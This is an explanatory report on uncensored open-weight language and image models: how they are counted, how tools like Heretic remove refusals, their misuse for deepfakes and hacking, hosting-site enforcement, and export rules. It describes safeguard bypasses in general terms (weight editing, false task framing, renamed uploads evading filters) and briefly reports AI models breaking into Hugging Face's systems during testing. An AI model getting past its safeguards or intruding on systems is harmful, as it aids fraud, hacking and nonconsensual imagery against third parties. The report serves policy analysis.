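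People who make uncensored models have followed the wider hobby in moving from Llama to Qwen. Chinese models accounted for 1% of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. Size also matters, since 41% of the uploads have 3 to 8 billion parameters and so fit on ordinary home computers.

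### Three counts of uncensored models

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models, more than three times the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted, even though Lin's data end eight months earlier. Compressed copies account for most of the difference.

| | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
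| Method | Keywords and known accounts, sorted by GPT-5 | Family links between models and training data | Keywords |
| All models | 12,182 | 11,598 | 8,608 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 8,647 | At least 4,609 |
| Other models | 4,018 | 2,951 | At most 3,999 |

The remaining differences come mainly from definitions. Lin and colleagues started with known examples and traced which other models and training data they were related to. This method finds models whose names don't show that they lack safeguards. But they counted any model without safeguards, so their list includes GPT-J and other models that never had refusals to remove. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also picks up models trained only to tell stories. 10a Labs counted only models that had been deliberately changed, but it started its count in 2024 and missed the first wave.

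10a Labs' numbers also depend on GPT-5, which sorted the models into categories in a single pass. No human checked the results, so nobody knows how many models are in the wrong category. All three studies count uploads, and several uploads can contain the same weights.

Download figures depend even more on the definition. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. Their ten most downloaded models account for 85 million, and five of the ten are base models that nobody had trained to refuse anything. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads for a narrower group of models, with data missing for about a tenth of them. A single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads, so uncensored models are a small part of what people download from Hugging Face.

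These totals don't measure the number of users, because one person may download a model again for each new computer or rented server. The share of downloads that went to compressed copies is also uncertain. Sokhansanj puts it at only 10%, yet attributes 21.5% of all downloads to the account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest maker of compressed copies. Sokhansanj counted unlabeled uploads as uncompressed and excluded others with unclear labels, so 10% is probably much too low.

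### What automation changed

Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how a language model works internally. Heretic, a free program by the German developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automated the job. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Makers published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the four and a half months that followed.

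Heretic probably did not cause all of this increase. It accounted for 54% of originals in early 2026, or about 183 of the 338. The other 155 were made with other methods, and that alone is well above the earlier average of 89. On these figures, Heretic would explain about three-quarters of the rise. The true share could be higher, because 38% of all originals have no label for the specific tool. It could also be lower, because some Heretic users would have managed with another method, and because the average of 89 covers nearly two years in which production may already have been growing.

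The program also brought in new makers, whose number rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. Slightly under half of Heretic users published only one model, compared with around 70% of people who removed refusals by fine-tuning.

Less changed for people who only wanted to use an uncensored model, because thousands were already available to download. Their main gains were probably speed and choice. One maker used Heretic to alter models from 72 families in 79 days. When a company releases a new open model, users may now wait only days for an uncensored version, and they no longer need a skilled volunteer to take an interest in it first.

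### Why applications grew before the tool existed

10a Labs examined 1,643 uncensored-model applications from GitHub. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, several months before Heretic was released.

The company's explanation is that application developers needed a convenient model rather than a larger selection. Someone writing a chatbot needs one model that users can install easily, so a thousand more on Hugging Face would make little difference. Ollama's one-command downloads met this need, and its library already included Dolphin, which 30% of the applications use.

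The explanation is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. AI coding assistants also improved greatly in 2025 and made every kind of application quicker to write. 10a Labs did not compare the applications it studied with similar ones that use ordinary models, so part of the growth may have little to do with uncensored models.

The classifier labelled 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware. It labelled the other 75% as ambiguous, so none counted as harmless, although 16% were tools for processing documents. Lin and colleagues got a very different result from an earlier, smaller sample. Two security professionals read through 229 applications on GitHub, judged most of them benign and found 14 (6%) designed for malicious services. All 14 offered content considered unsuitable for the workplace,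 11 as role-play (including one that imitates Hitler) and three as stories.

The two studies define malice differently, and the shares they report don't measure use. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each. Stars work as public bookmarks, so the low average suggests that many of the applications are personal projects with hardly any other users.

### How often altered models comply, and how well they work

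Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unmodified ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One poorly protected DeepSeek model, which complied with 39%, raised the unmodified models' average; the other four averaged about 14%. GPT-5 judged the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's judgement on compliance in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

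Complying with these prompts is not always dangerous. One asks for a script to defraud elderly people. Another asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which counts as unsafe because Chinese rules restrict it. Compliance with harmful instructions still rose from about zero to more than 75%. Larger altered models did not consistently comply more often than smaller ones.

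Lin and colleagues found that uncensored models answered 69% of 55 other prompts, while censored models answered 23%. They also compared models with their parent models.

| How someone made the new model | Prompts the source models answered | Prompts the new models answered |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

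Compression hardly affected compliance, so a redistributor's compressed copy behaves much like the maker's model. Even the altered models left a fifth to a third of the prompts unanswered, so the label "uncensored" is often an exaggeration. The 69% is also rougher than Sokhansanj's figure, because the test counted any response without a refusal phrase as an answer, even if it was nonsense.

Removing refusals seems to reduce a model's general ability only slightly. Arditi and colleagues found small effects on most tests, with a clearer drop on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A popular altered Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scores 83.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 84.4% for the original, a gap that could be chance. On one version of TruthfulQA, it scores 34.5% against 40.3%. In Sokhansanj's test, about 3% of the altered models' responses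 were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models produced none.

A user would hardly notice most of these losses. The lower TruthfulQA score may matter more, since a model that complies with harmful requests may also be more likely to repeat popular falsehoods. Neither compliance study checked whether the dangerous answers were correct or went beyond what a search engine would find. A compliant model with 8 billion parameters may give confident instructions that don't work.

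### Documented misuse

With home use hidden from developers, most evidence of misuse comes from online services and from what users say in public.

The clearest case is Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service whose chat group had more than 14,000 active users. Lin and colleagues found that it ran two Dolphin models under new names. Journalists had reported in 2024 that the service contained prompts describing child sexual abuse. Muah.AI bans such prompts and began removing them, but some users disguised them. Users of at least 183 accounts said they had paid for memberships, which cost $19.99 a month or more. The researchers identified 52 web services that used uncensored models, 37 of them for role-play with sexual or other adult content. Much of this activity involves adults and fictional characters, so the number of services is a poor guide to the harm.

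The researchers found 32 posts about uncensored models on three criminal forums. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, and the other 12 explained how to set up an alternative at home. WormGPT's seller said it used GPT-J. If so, one of the best-known criminal chatbots ran on a model that was never trained to refuse requests, and a ban on altered models would not have covered it.

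WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, collects more recent examples. Someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls was referred to Heretic. These cases show that people with criminal aims know about and want uncensored models. They don't establish that the models gave correct help, and none involves a completed attack or fraud that has been traced to one.

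That is weak reassurance, because a criminal who uses a model at home leaves no record with a company. But WYSU notes that people have used popular chatbots that have safeguards to plan mass violence and create sexual images of children. Some misuse of uncensored models would therefore have happened without them, though perhaps with more effort and a greater risk of detection.

### The makers' case and the critics' reply

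Weidmann defended his program on political grounds, telling WYSU that a very small group of companies decided what was acceptable to ask an AI, which created "a stifling intellectual climate". He compared a language model to a search engine and considered criminal use unavoidable with any tool. He also argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent. *Le créateur de l'outil de dé-censure de l'IA Heretic* reports that he died in November 2026.

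Political censorship is his best example of the problem, though refusals are only part of it. DeepSeek's models avoid subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained one of the models to answer questions on these subjects, and the result is the second most liked model on Lin and colleagues' list. Few people outside the Chinese government would call this misuse, yet the study counts it alongside models for writing malware.

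Users also complain about needless refusals. A novelist and a poisoner can ask the same question about poisons, so training a model to refuse more of the dangerous requests usually makes it refuse more of the innocent ones. Security researchers also need uncensored models, because testing a company's defences involves writing code that ordinary models refuse to write. Even critics accept that these models have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WYSU that they can help catch criminals, and Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that police could use them to simulate attacks.

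Schwartz objects that nothing limits the models to these users. Removing refusals used to be a job for a senior data scientist, he said, and now anyone with a $400 laptop can do it. Hunter worries most that an altered model may respond to a bomb plan with cheerful enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. This is a good reply to Weidmann's comparison, since a search engine doesn't praise a plan or answer follow-up questions about it.

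Other critics claim more than the evidence supports. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, said frontier capability was now available to anyone, without guardrails. But the open models that come close to the frontier are far too large for most hobbyists' computers. Kurtz and Schwartz also sell protection against such threats. Their warning will become more accurate, because each new generation of models small enough to run on a home computer is more capable.

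Weidmann's argument is strongest when a refusal protects a company's reputation or a government's version of history, and weakest when it protects someone else, such as the target of a fraud. The common methods for removing refusals do not separate these cases well. Arditi and colleagues' edit weakens refusals in general, so someone who only wants a franker assistant for writing novels gets a model that will also help with a phishing email.

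Sokhansanj suggests letting communities or individuals adjust a model's values, so that fewer people feel they need a fully uncensored one. This could satisfy the novelist and perhaps the historian. It would not have satisfied Weidmann if a company still set the limits of the adjustment. He had been working to keep Heretic available in case hosting sites removed altered models.

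## What hosting sites' rules changed for deepfake and uncensored models

Hosting sites have removed some uncensored text models, but they have deleted far more image models that hobbyists made to depict real people. In 2025 Civitai, the busiest site for sharing these image models, banned them altogether. Users had already downloaded the files millions of times, so the ban is a good test of how well a website's rules can control models that are already public.

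### Add-on files for depicting real people

On its own, the open image generator Stable Diffusion is not very good at drawing a particular person. Hobbyists solve this with LoRA, the fine-tuning method that needs little computing power and leaves the original model unchanged. For example, someone trains an add-on file on photographs of one woman, and anyone who loads the file alongside the base model can then put her into almost any scene. The results are deepfakes, realistic artificial images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that training such a file can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer, based on makers' descriptions and online tutorials.

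Civitai opened in November 2022 and made these files easy to find by showing them with tags and sample images. Users could tip makers in a virtual currency called Buzz or post "bounties" for new work. On some bounties for a real person's likeness, Civitai displayed a notice saying that only work-safe, non-commercial images were allowed and that the person could request removal, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026).

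Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, and one had shared 975. Uploaders received about $1,500 in tips for all of these models combined, so tips cannot have been much of a motive. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

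The Oxford researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer image generator. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these models and Hugging Face 197. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), a University of Zurich study, found 33,804 add-on files flagged in Civitai's own data as depicting real people in January 2025. That is close to the Oxford study's overall total, and the files made up 15% of all add-on files on the site.

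Neither study shows how many sexual images people made at home. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" but only 0.2% had the tag "nude". Makers had reason to be discreet, because Civitai forbade sexual depictions of real people on its own pages. It did not forbid models that could produce them, so a maker could comply by choosing non-sexual sample pictures.

Civitai was much stricter about images of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse imagery, so it was evidently able to screen uploads when it chose to. Hawkins and colleagues found no model intended for photorealistic images of minors.

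### Payment companies and the ban of May 2025

Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Journalists had been reporting on the site's deepfakes since 2023, but their reporting had not led to a ban. Early in May, Civitai told users that pressure from payment processors was forcing it to change its content rules. When it imposed the ban later that month, it gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites a separate 404 Media report that a credit card processor cut the site off.

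Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai mainly cited legal compliance in its announcement. The threat to its income was probably the more important reason, because the American law on intimate deepfakes that passed that month covered images rather than models.

Before the ban was announced, users began organizing on the chat service Discord to save the models, and hundreds joined. They re-uploaded files to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so someone searching for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website listed what each file was.

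Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media used a list of them from Wagner and Cetinic and found more than 5,000, roughly one in ten, on Hugging Face. These may account for more than a tenth of the deleted models' use, because people saving files in a hurry may well have started with the most popular ones. In the Oxford data, the 100 most popular models were 0.3% of the total but had almost 10% of the downloads.

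### How much stayed available

Several studies have since measured availability, but none compares the supply of models of real people on all sites before and after the ban. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, come closest. They searched eight sites and found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that the sites prohibit or restrict. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. However, three-quarters of the models in the study were for sexual content in general, and only 935 depicted real people. The ban also came too late in May to affect that month's total much.

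The study shows how quickly people copy models when they expect a site to delete them. Civitai tightened its safety rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, an archive site that collects links to models and copies of them received almost four-fifths of the models it added that month. Most of the originals stayed on Civitai, so this looks more like a precaution than a migration, as Wang and colleagues call it. By 2026, 997 of the 8,318 models they found on the archive (12%) had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive.

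Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, report a much higher figure. They followed a board on the forum 4chan for 41 days in early 2026 and collected links to models that users shared there. Nearly all the sexual models were on a single archive site, and their original host had deleted 63% of those at least once.

The researchers counted only links that still worked, so their sample excludes any model that had vanished completely, and the 63% is not the share of deleted models that survive. The 12% has the same limitation. Of these figures, only 404 Media's starts from a list of deleted models, and it covers just one site.

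Some evidence suggests that the ban made models harder to get. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied 282,154 posts on another 4chan board from June to November 2025. One user complained that since the ban people had to make their own private versions, and that files for two celebrities could not be found. Mentions of models, guides and file-sharing services rose briefly in July and August. The researchers suggest that sharing had moved from Civitai to the forum, but they have no data from before the ban for comparison.

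The ban probably reduced access most for casual users. Before May 2025, anyone could find a model of a famous person by searching for the name on Civitai. Afterwards, they had to know of an archive or train a model themselves. People already active on these forums could do either.

Deleting models of named people offered less protection to people who are not famous. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the sexual deepfakes on the board they studied depicted ordinary people, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of this difference must come from the choice of forum, since a large site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. But newer tools also need just one photograph and no add-on file for the person, so the deletions don't affect these tools.

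### Hugging Face and nudification tools

Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford quoted a Hugging Face rule against content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, which would cover nearly every model of a real person. But 404 Media later found no explicit ban on such models, only on sexual content created without consent.

Enforcement was slow under either reading. The re-uploaded models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face later removed some of the tools that the two outlets found.

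In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was offering more than a dozen add-on files for making nude deepfakes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. The file names left little doubt about the purpose, because they showed that the tools were meant for a model used mainly for pornography. None of the files had an age check. Most users from Transformer's 2025 investigation still seemed to have accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

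Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. In mid-2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* tested popular image-editing Spaces with requests to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Only 3% showed any sign of checking their output. Of the requests the organization monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all monitored requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualize someone.

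Hugging Face has less excuse for these findings than for the survival of a deleted file. It cannot recall a model that someone has downloaded, but it can switch off a Space or require a filter on it, and the change applies to every later visitor. Companies that run models for customers can do the same with the models they host. Wang and colleagues found that two such companies offered 3,930 of the models in their study.

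On 30 July 2026, Senator Margaret Hassan (2026) wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. She asked, among other things, how someone could report that a tool on the site had been used to make intimate images of them. She requested answers by 20 August.

### Uncensored text models and the offensive-hacking label

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. It is unclear how this applies to the thousands of text models whose makers have only removed the refusals. Such a model will write malicious code on request, but its maker may not have designed it for that.

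In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese open-weight model. The altered version's name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same maker still offered another GLM-5.3 version altered to remove refusals, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. In the maker's own tests, this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account still offered a version described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

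The models have some dangerous abilities. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in another set of tests it complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed.

If Hugging Face objected to the model's name, it was enforcing a rule about advertising, which a maker can satisfy by renaming the file. Deepfake makers on Civitai similarly chose harmless sample pictures. Wang and colleagues found 66 image models whose makers had misspelled sensitive words in the names, apparently to get past keyword filters. A rule about names may still keep people who search for a hacking tool from finding a model, but it doesn't change what the model can do.

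Enforcing a rule about what models can do would require testing them, and Hugging Face hosts millions. Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face intervenes against uncensored models only when users report them. A site could detect exact copies by their hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that stay the same when someone renames the file. Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted Civitai models included their hashes, so Hugging Face could have checked uploads against it. But changing a file even slightly produces a new hash, and so does compressing a text model.

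### Removing the accounts that copy models

Three accounts produced about half of the compressed copies of uncensored text models that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* infers that acting against a few accounts like these would affect more of the supply than similar action against the models' makers, who are numerous and mostly publish one model each.

One of the three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from the site with its 936 copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed it. It says the copies persist elsewhere, but it did not measure how many, or whether downloads fell.

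The inference depends on whether a site deletes only the original model or its copies too. Many uploads list the model they came from, so Hugging Face could often delete a model together with its copies.

| What the site deletes | Uploads removed | What stays on the site |
|---|---|---|
| The three redistributors' uncensored copies | 4,205 | All the originals and 48% of the copies |
| The most copied maker's originals | 192 | About 1,800 copies of them |
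| The same originals and their copies | About 2,000 | Other makers' versions of the same base models |

The redistributors are therefore the better target if a site deletes only an account's own uploads. If the site also follows the links between models, acting against one maker removes about twice as many uploads as Triangle104's disappearance did.

Counting uploads also exaggerates what either approach would achieve, because a user needs only one working copy. If three accounts have each uploaded a compressed copy of the same model, deleting one account removes a third of the copies but leaves the model as available as before. To test the inference properly, 10a Labs would have to count the models that had no ready-to-run copy left after Triangle104 disappeared.

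Redistributors are also easy to replace. The largest account runs a partly automated system, and someone else could set up a similar one or open a new account under another name. The original models would still be available to compress, and a third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified were already on other hosting sites. Many application developers get their models through Ollama, where a Hugging Face rule would not apply. But a new account would need time to attract users, so removing a large one might cause some delay and inconvenience, mainly for people who can't compress a model themselves.

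Closing whole accounts would harm people who use ordinary models. Closing the third redistributor's account would delete about 70 ordinary models for each uncensored one. The largest account looks like a better target, since 10a Labs says 80% of its output is uncensored, though that figure may be too high. The company puts the third account's share at 6%, but its 364 uncensored models are only 1.4% of its more than 26,000. Deleting only the uncensored models would spare the ordinary ones, but it would still take the uncensored ones away from security testers and others with lawful uses.

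### Laws on intimate deepfakes and abuse imagery

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, websites where the public posts content have had to let victims request removal and to take the images down within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

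Medeiros and colleagues point out that the law does not cover people who share the tools, teach others to use them or ask for the images. A victim can have a picture taken down, but not the add-on file that produced it, because the file is not a picture. In Britain, making and sharing such images are both crimes. Parliament has also passed a ban on supplying the tools, though it was not yet in force in June 2026, according to Transformer.

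The European Parliament went further on 16 June 2026, when it approved a ban on AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without consent and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It applies both to companies that develop the systems and to users who create intimate images of real people, AI Forensics reports. It was due to take effect on 2 December if the Council of the EU also adopted it. Medeiros and colleagues had expected a delay until at least December 2027. A Space that undresses people on request looks like a prohibited system. It is less clear whether a site breaks the rule by storing an add-on file that works only when loaded into another program.

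Child abuse imagery was already illegal in all of these places, and American law requires online services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they find it. In 2025 the centre received more than 30,000 reports of users trying to generate such material with AI, a count that leaves out anyone who runs a model at home.

Early evidence on the American law is discouraging. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed about a week after it became clear that the bill would pass. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared the deepfake section of each of three other forums with that forum's sections for other kinds of pornography, weighted to form a suitable baseline. People shared and requested more deepfakes on all three forums, and in some cases new contributors arrived.

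The rise shows that activity moved elsewhere, but not that the total grew, because activity on MrDeepfakes had ended. The study also cannot separate the law's effect from that of the closure, and Civitai's ban followed within weeks. The duty to remove images had not yet taken effect, so the study provides little evidence of how well that part of the law works.

Users on 4chan knew about the law but mostly dismissed it. When one asked in October 2025 whether anyone had been arrested, another replied that no one had and that people were still posting deepfakes every day. But some long-standing members moved their more extreme material to private groups on an encrypted messaging app, which they believed the law did not cover. This makes the material harder to find for newcomers, but also for victims and police. The main official action against Hugging Face that became public in 2026 was Hassan's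 letter, which contained questions and imposed no penalty.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, which will put the largest collection of open models under the control of the leading maker of AI chips. Taha reports that Nvidia promised developers they could choose freely among models, software and cloud services, and would not need its hardware to build on the site. Delangue and his Hugging Face co-founders will stay, and he says they will run an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia.

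Eric Hartford, who makes the uncensored Dolphin models, doubts this. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji*, that ownership by Nvidia would give Hugging Face a reason to favour Nvidia's chips over competitors'. In 2025 Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to protect its independence.

The promises cover neutrality between products but not what the site will remove. Nvidia expects open models to become a major source of income as its largest customers design their own chips, so it has a reason to keep the collection large. But it also has a reputation to protect with businesses and governments. Payment companies would find it harder to pressure Hugging Face than Civitai, because Nvidia does not depend on card payments from hobbyists. Pressure from large customers might work better, but in November, two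 months after the agreement, models advertised for hacking were still on the site.

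## Limits set before release: export rules, delayed weights and filtered training data

Hugging Face can delete a model from its own pages but not from anyone's computer, so limits must be set before the developer publishes the weights if they are to reach every user. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" if the model has dangerous abilities. Governments can still restrict drones after people start using them, because drone users have to keep buying parts.

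### What people can download in 2026

The Beijing company Z.ai, or Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and those of GLM-5.3 in late August. Each model has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for any one token (a word or part of a word). This reduces computation but not memory, since the computer must still hold all the weights. At 4 bits per weight, each model takes about 377 GB, so most hobbyists would have to rent a machine. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters. It takes 160 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a few very expensive desktop computers.

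AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, and the model did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test is better at ranking models than at predicting what they could do to a real company.

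*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes results on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, scored 57.2%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks. Its refusals seem to depend heavily on whether the user admits to a bad purpose.

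Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training the same base model further. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected and more than doubled on tests of developing cyberattacks. Japan's AI safety institute found an increase of the same size, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers tests by the security company Irregular that compared the model with closed ones, and Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) summarizes comparisons by Anthropic and CAISI.

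| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench score | 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks in 410 attempts | 50, against 56 for Mythos Preview | Vonk |
| Irregular | 13 simulated attacks with several stages | Completed three at least once, its best result for an open model | AsiaOne |
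| CAISI | Combined hacking ability | About four months behind the best American models | Vonk |

The results from Anthropic and CAISI are consistent. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open model that nearly matched it in August was about four months behind.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. According to Vonk, giving the model a false explanation of the task worked in 64% of tests, and editing its refusals out of the weights worked in 100%. Neither approach worked on Claude, partly because Anthropic sells its models without giving users the ability to edit the weights. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the conclusion that open weights are dangerous, but the central finding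 is still credible because CAISI and AISI also say that people can remove an open model's safeguards.

The editing cost Anthropic a few thousand dollars in computing. Vonk adds that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

There is little evidence of harm so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. But attacks with a private copy would be hard to trace. The security consultant Jason Baker told Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found was not very good. He had also seen users of Russian-language forums discuss how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking.

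Defenders use these models too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that when AI models OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because safeguards prevented American models from helping.

### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, added model weights to the technologies that need an export licence. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May (Thompson Hine, 2025).

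The rule covered closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It left out open models because American export law does not control published software or technology. National Law Review describes two further concessions. The threshold would rise if someone published an open model trained with more operations, so that closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest open one never needed a licence. A company that built a closed model from an open one needed a licence only if its extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the largest open model, whichever was higher.

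These provisions reflected how little point there was in withholding something that foreigners could already download. They also left hobbyists entirely outside the rule. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text, so a model with GLM-5.2's 40 billion active parameters would need more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is over eleven times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. The rule would therefore almost certainly not have covered GLM-5.2, even if it had been American and closed.

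On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Chip controls and Chinese open models

The United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. In January 2025 it added Zhipu AI to its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to the company. About a year and a half later, Zhipu published the world's most capable open model.

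The chip controls may still account for some of the four months by which GLM-5.3 trailed, though nobody can observe how good it would have been with unlimited chips. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, said that China still lacked the best chips and enough data to compete at the frontier. The controls delay the training of large models but don't limit who gets the weights afterwards.

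Chinese companies have found ways to manage with fewer chips. Z.ai got all of GLM-5.3's gains from further training, so it did not have to build a new base model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that skill is the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match leading American ones, since the team has been publishing GLM models since 2021. The security company Graphistry offered a different explanation for GLM-5.2, that Z.ai might have trained it on the answers of American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and Graphistry's suspicion remains unproven. If it is right, chip controls would not have prevented this, because a company can collect answers through an ordinary account.

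A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to design models that use less computing, which benefits everyone who runs them. AISI estimates that a long attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though that model did not get as far. Prices depend on much besides computing, so the chip controls can explain at most part of this difference.

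### The June 2026 order and its substitute

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict models already in use. Its directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the affected models offline for everyone, according to The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates their return to 1 July.

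Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, four days after the order. PulseAugur's *US restricts Anthropic's 'Mythos-class' AI, Zhipu AI releases open-weight GLM-5.2* claims that the restriction prompted the release, but gives no evidence.

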